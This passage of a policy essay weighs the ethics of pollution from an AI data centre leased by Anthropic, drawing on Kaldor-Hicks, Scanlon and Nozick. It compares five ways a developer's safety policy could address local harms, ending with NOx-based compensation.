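Cost-benefit tests usually rest on a principle that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay, so a data centre can pass the test even if the neighbours who breathe its exhaust get no compensation.

Many philosophers find this unacceptable. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. The crew can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however large the audience, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. Someone who accepts this will reject the claim that millions of slightly faster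 software projects outweigh a child's asthma.

The argument is weaker when the benefit is avoiding a pandemic, since each person saved has as strong a complaint as the child. It is also hard to apply to fine particles, because the 4.4 deaths a year are spread over several states and each person's risk rises very little. A rule against imposing tiny risks without consent would also prohibit driving.

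Robert Nozick, a strict defender of individual rights, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society can't forbid all pollution. He suggested allowing an activity if the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate those it harms. A developer could easily meet that standard, since the $49 million a year is about a third of 1% of the rent that Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX.

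Anthropic's and Microsoft's promises about electricity bills do not depend on whether AI's benefits outweigh the cost to households. It is difficult to see why a company should owe a household for a higher bill but not for dirtier air, since the main difference seems to be that the household can see the amount on its bill.

Requiring consent from the people harmed would cause developers much greater trouble when applied to the risk of human extinction. According to Grist, Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nobody has consented to that risk either, and nobody would survive to be compensated. A developer that justifies its models by their large total benefits can't consistently reject that reasoning when the harms are local. If it instead accepts that the neighbours have a right not to be harmed,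 it has to explain why the rest of humanity doesn't have the same right.

### Five ways to change the policy

A developer could take these harms into account in several ways. The table shows what each would have required of Anthropic when its lease expanded to include Colossus 2.

| Design | What it would require |
|---|---|
| A wider definition of risk | Treat the exhaust as a threat in every Risk Report |
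| A procurement annex | Publish the site's power source, permits and estimated emissions every three to six months |
| A separate policy with equal governance | Have a named officer check the lease against written procurement rules |
| Minimum conditions for suppliers | Insist on SCR and undisputed permits, or turn the site down |
| Compensation | Pay for the estimated damage each year |

Widening the definition of catastrophic risk is the least attractive option. If it included a few deaths a year from exhaust, it would also have to include any other harm of that size, and the policy's remedies would still not suit pollution.

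An annex is much easier, because Anthropic could add one to its next Risk Report without amending the policy. Nothing stops it from publishing more than the policy requires. At least 200 employees see the full text of each report, so some of them could object to a misleading account of a site. However, disclosure alone would not reduce any turbine's emissions, and it would work mainly by embarrassing the company.

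Outside review of the annex would require a small amendment to Anthropic's rules for reviewers. Anthropic already lets different reviewers take different sections according to their expertise, but all of them must have significant experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, so an air-quality scientist would not qualify. Review of a single section can have an effect. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then published a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

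With a separate policy, virologists wouldn't have to assess pollution, and the policy could set limits that an annex can't. But it could also be weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy in ways that outsiders wouldn't notice. "Equal governance" should mean that it includes the safeguards in Anthropic's own rules, which are a responsible officer, a public change log, board approval for amendments, protection for employees who report breaches, and a yearly check by a third party. That check covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so a procurement policy would also need measurements of smokestack emissions.

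Anthropic says that having to meet its ASL-3 standard drove it to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, which is some evidence that firm rules change its behaviour. Its newer Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Cleaner power could be such a goal, much like the timetable that Greenpeace wants. But a goal is too weak for the worst local pollution, because a developer that badly needs computing power will miss it just when the neighbours need it to be met.

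Minimum conditions avoid that problem, and they don't depend on anyone's estimate of the odds of extinction. For example, a developer can follow a rule against uncontrolled turbines near homes without estimating those odds. But a fixed rule will sometimes give a bad result, such as ruling out a remote site where a month of uncontrolled exhaust would hurt almost nobody. The policy could allow exceptions that the board approves, with a published reason and an expiry date to prevent a temporary exception from lasting as long as Southaven's temporary turbines.

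Compensation is the best way to deal with whatever pollution remains after the other measures, but it shouldn't replace them, because money can't restore a life and a developer could come to regard the payment as a fee for polluting. A fund for clinics and air filters around the site would help the people who live close enough to hear the turbines. But half of the estimated deaths occur more than 150 kilometres away, and nobody will ever know which deaths the pollution caused, so the remedy for people that far away has to be less pollution.

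The payment could help with that too if it depended on emissions. Suppose Anthropic's lease required the landlord to pay the fund $26,000 for every tonne of NOx, the main estimate of the damage each tonne does. The landlord would owe about $49 million a year for the Southaven fleet, or about $6 million with SCR on every turbine. Over a long stay, the landlord would save more than the equipment costs. Over a short stay, the savings wouldn't cover the equipment, so keeping the air clean would require a minimum condition.
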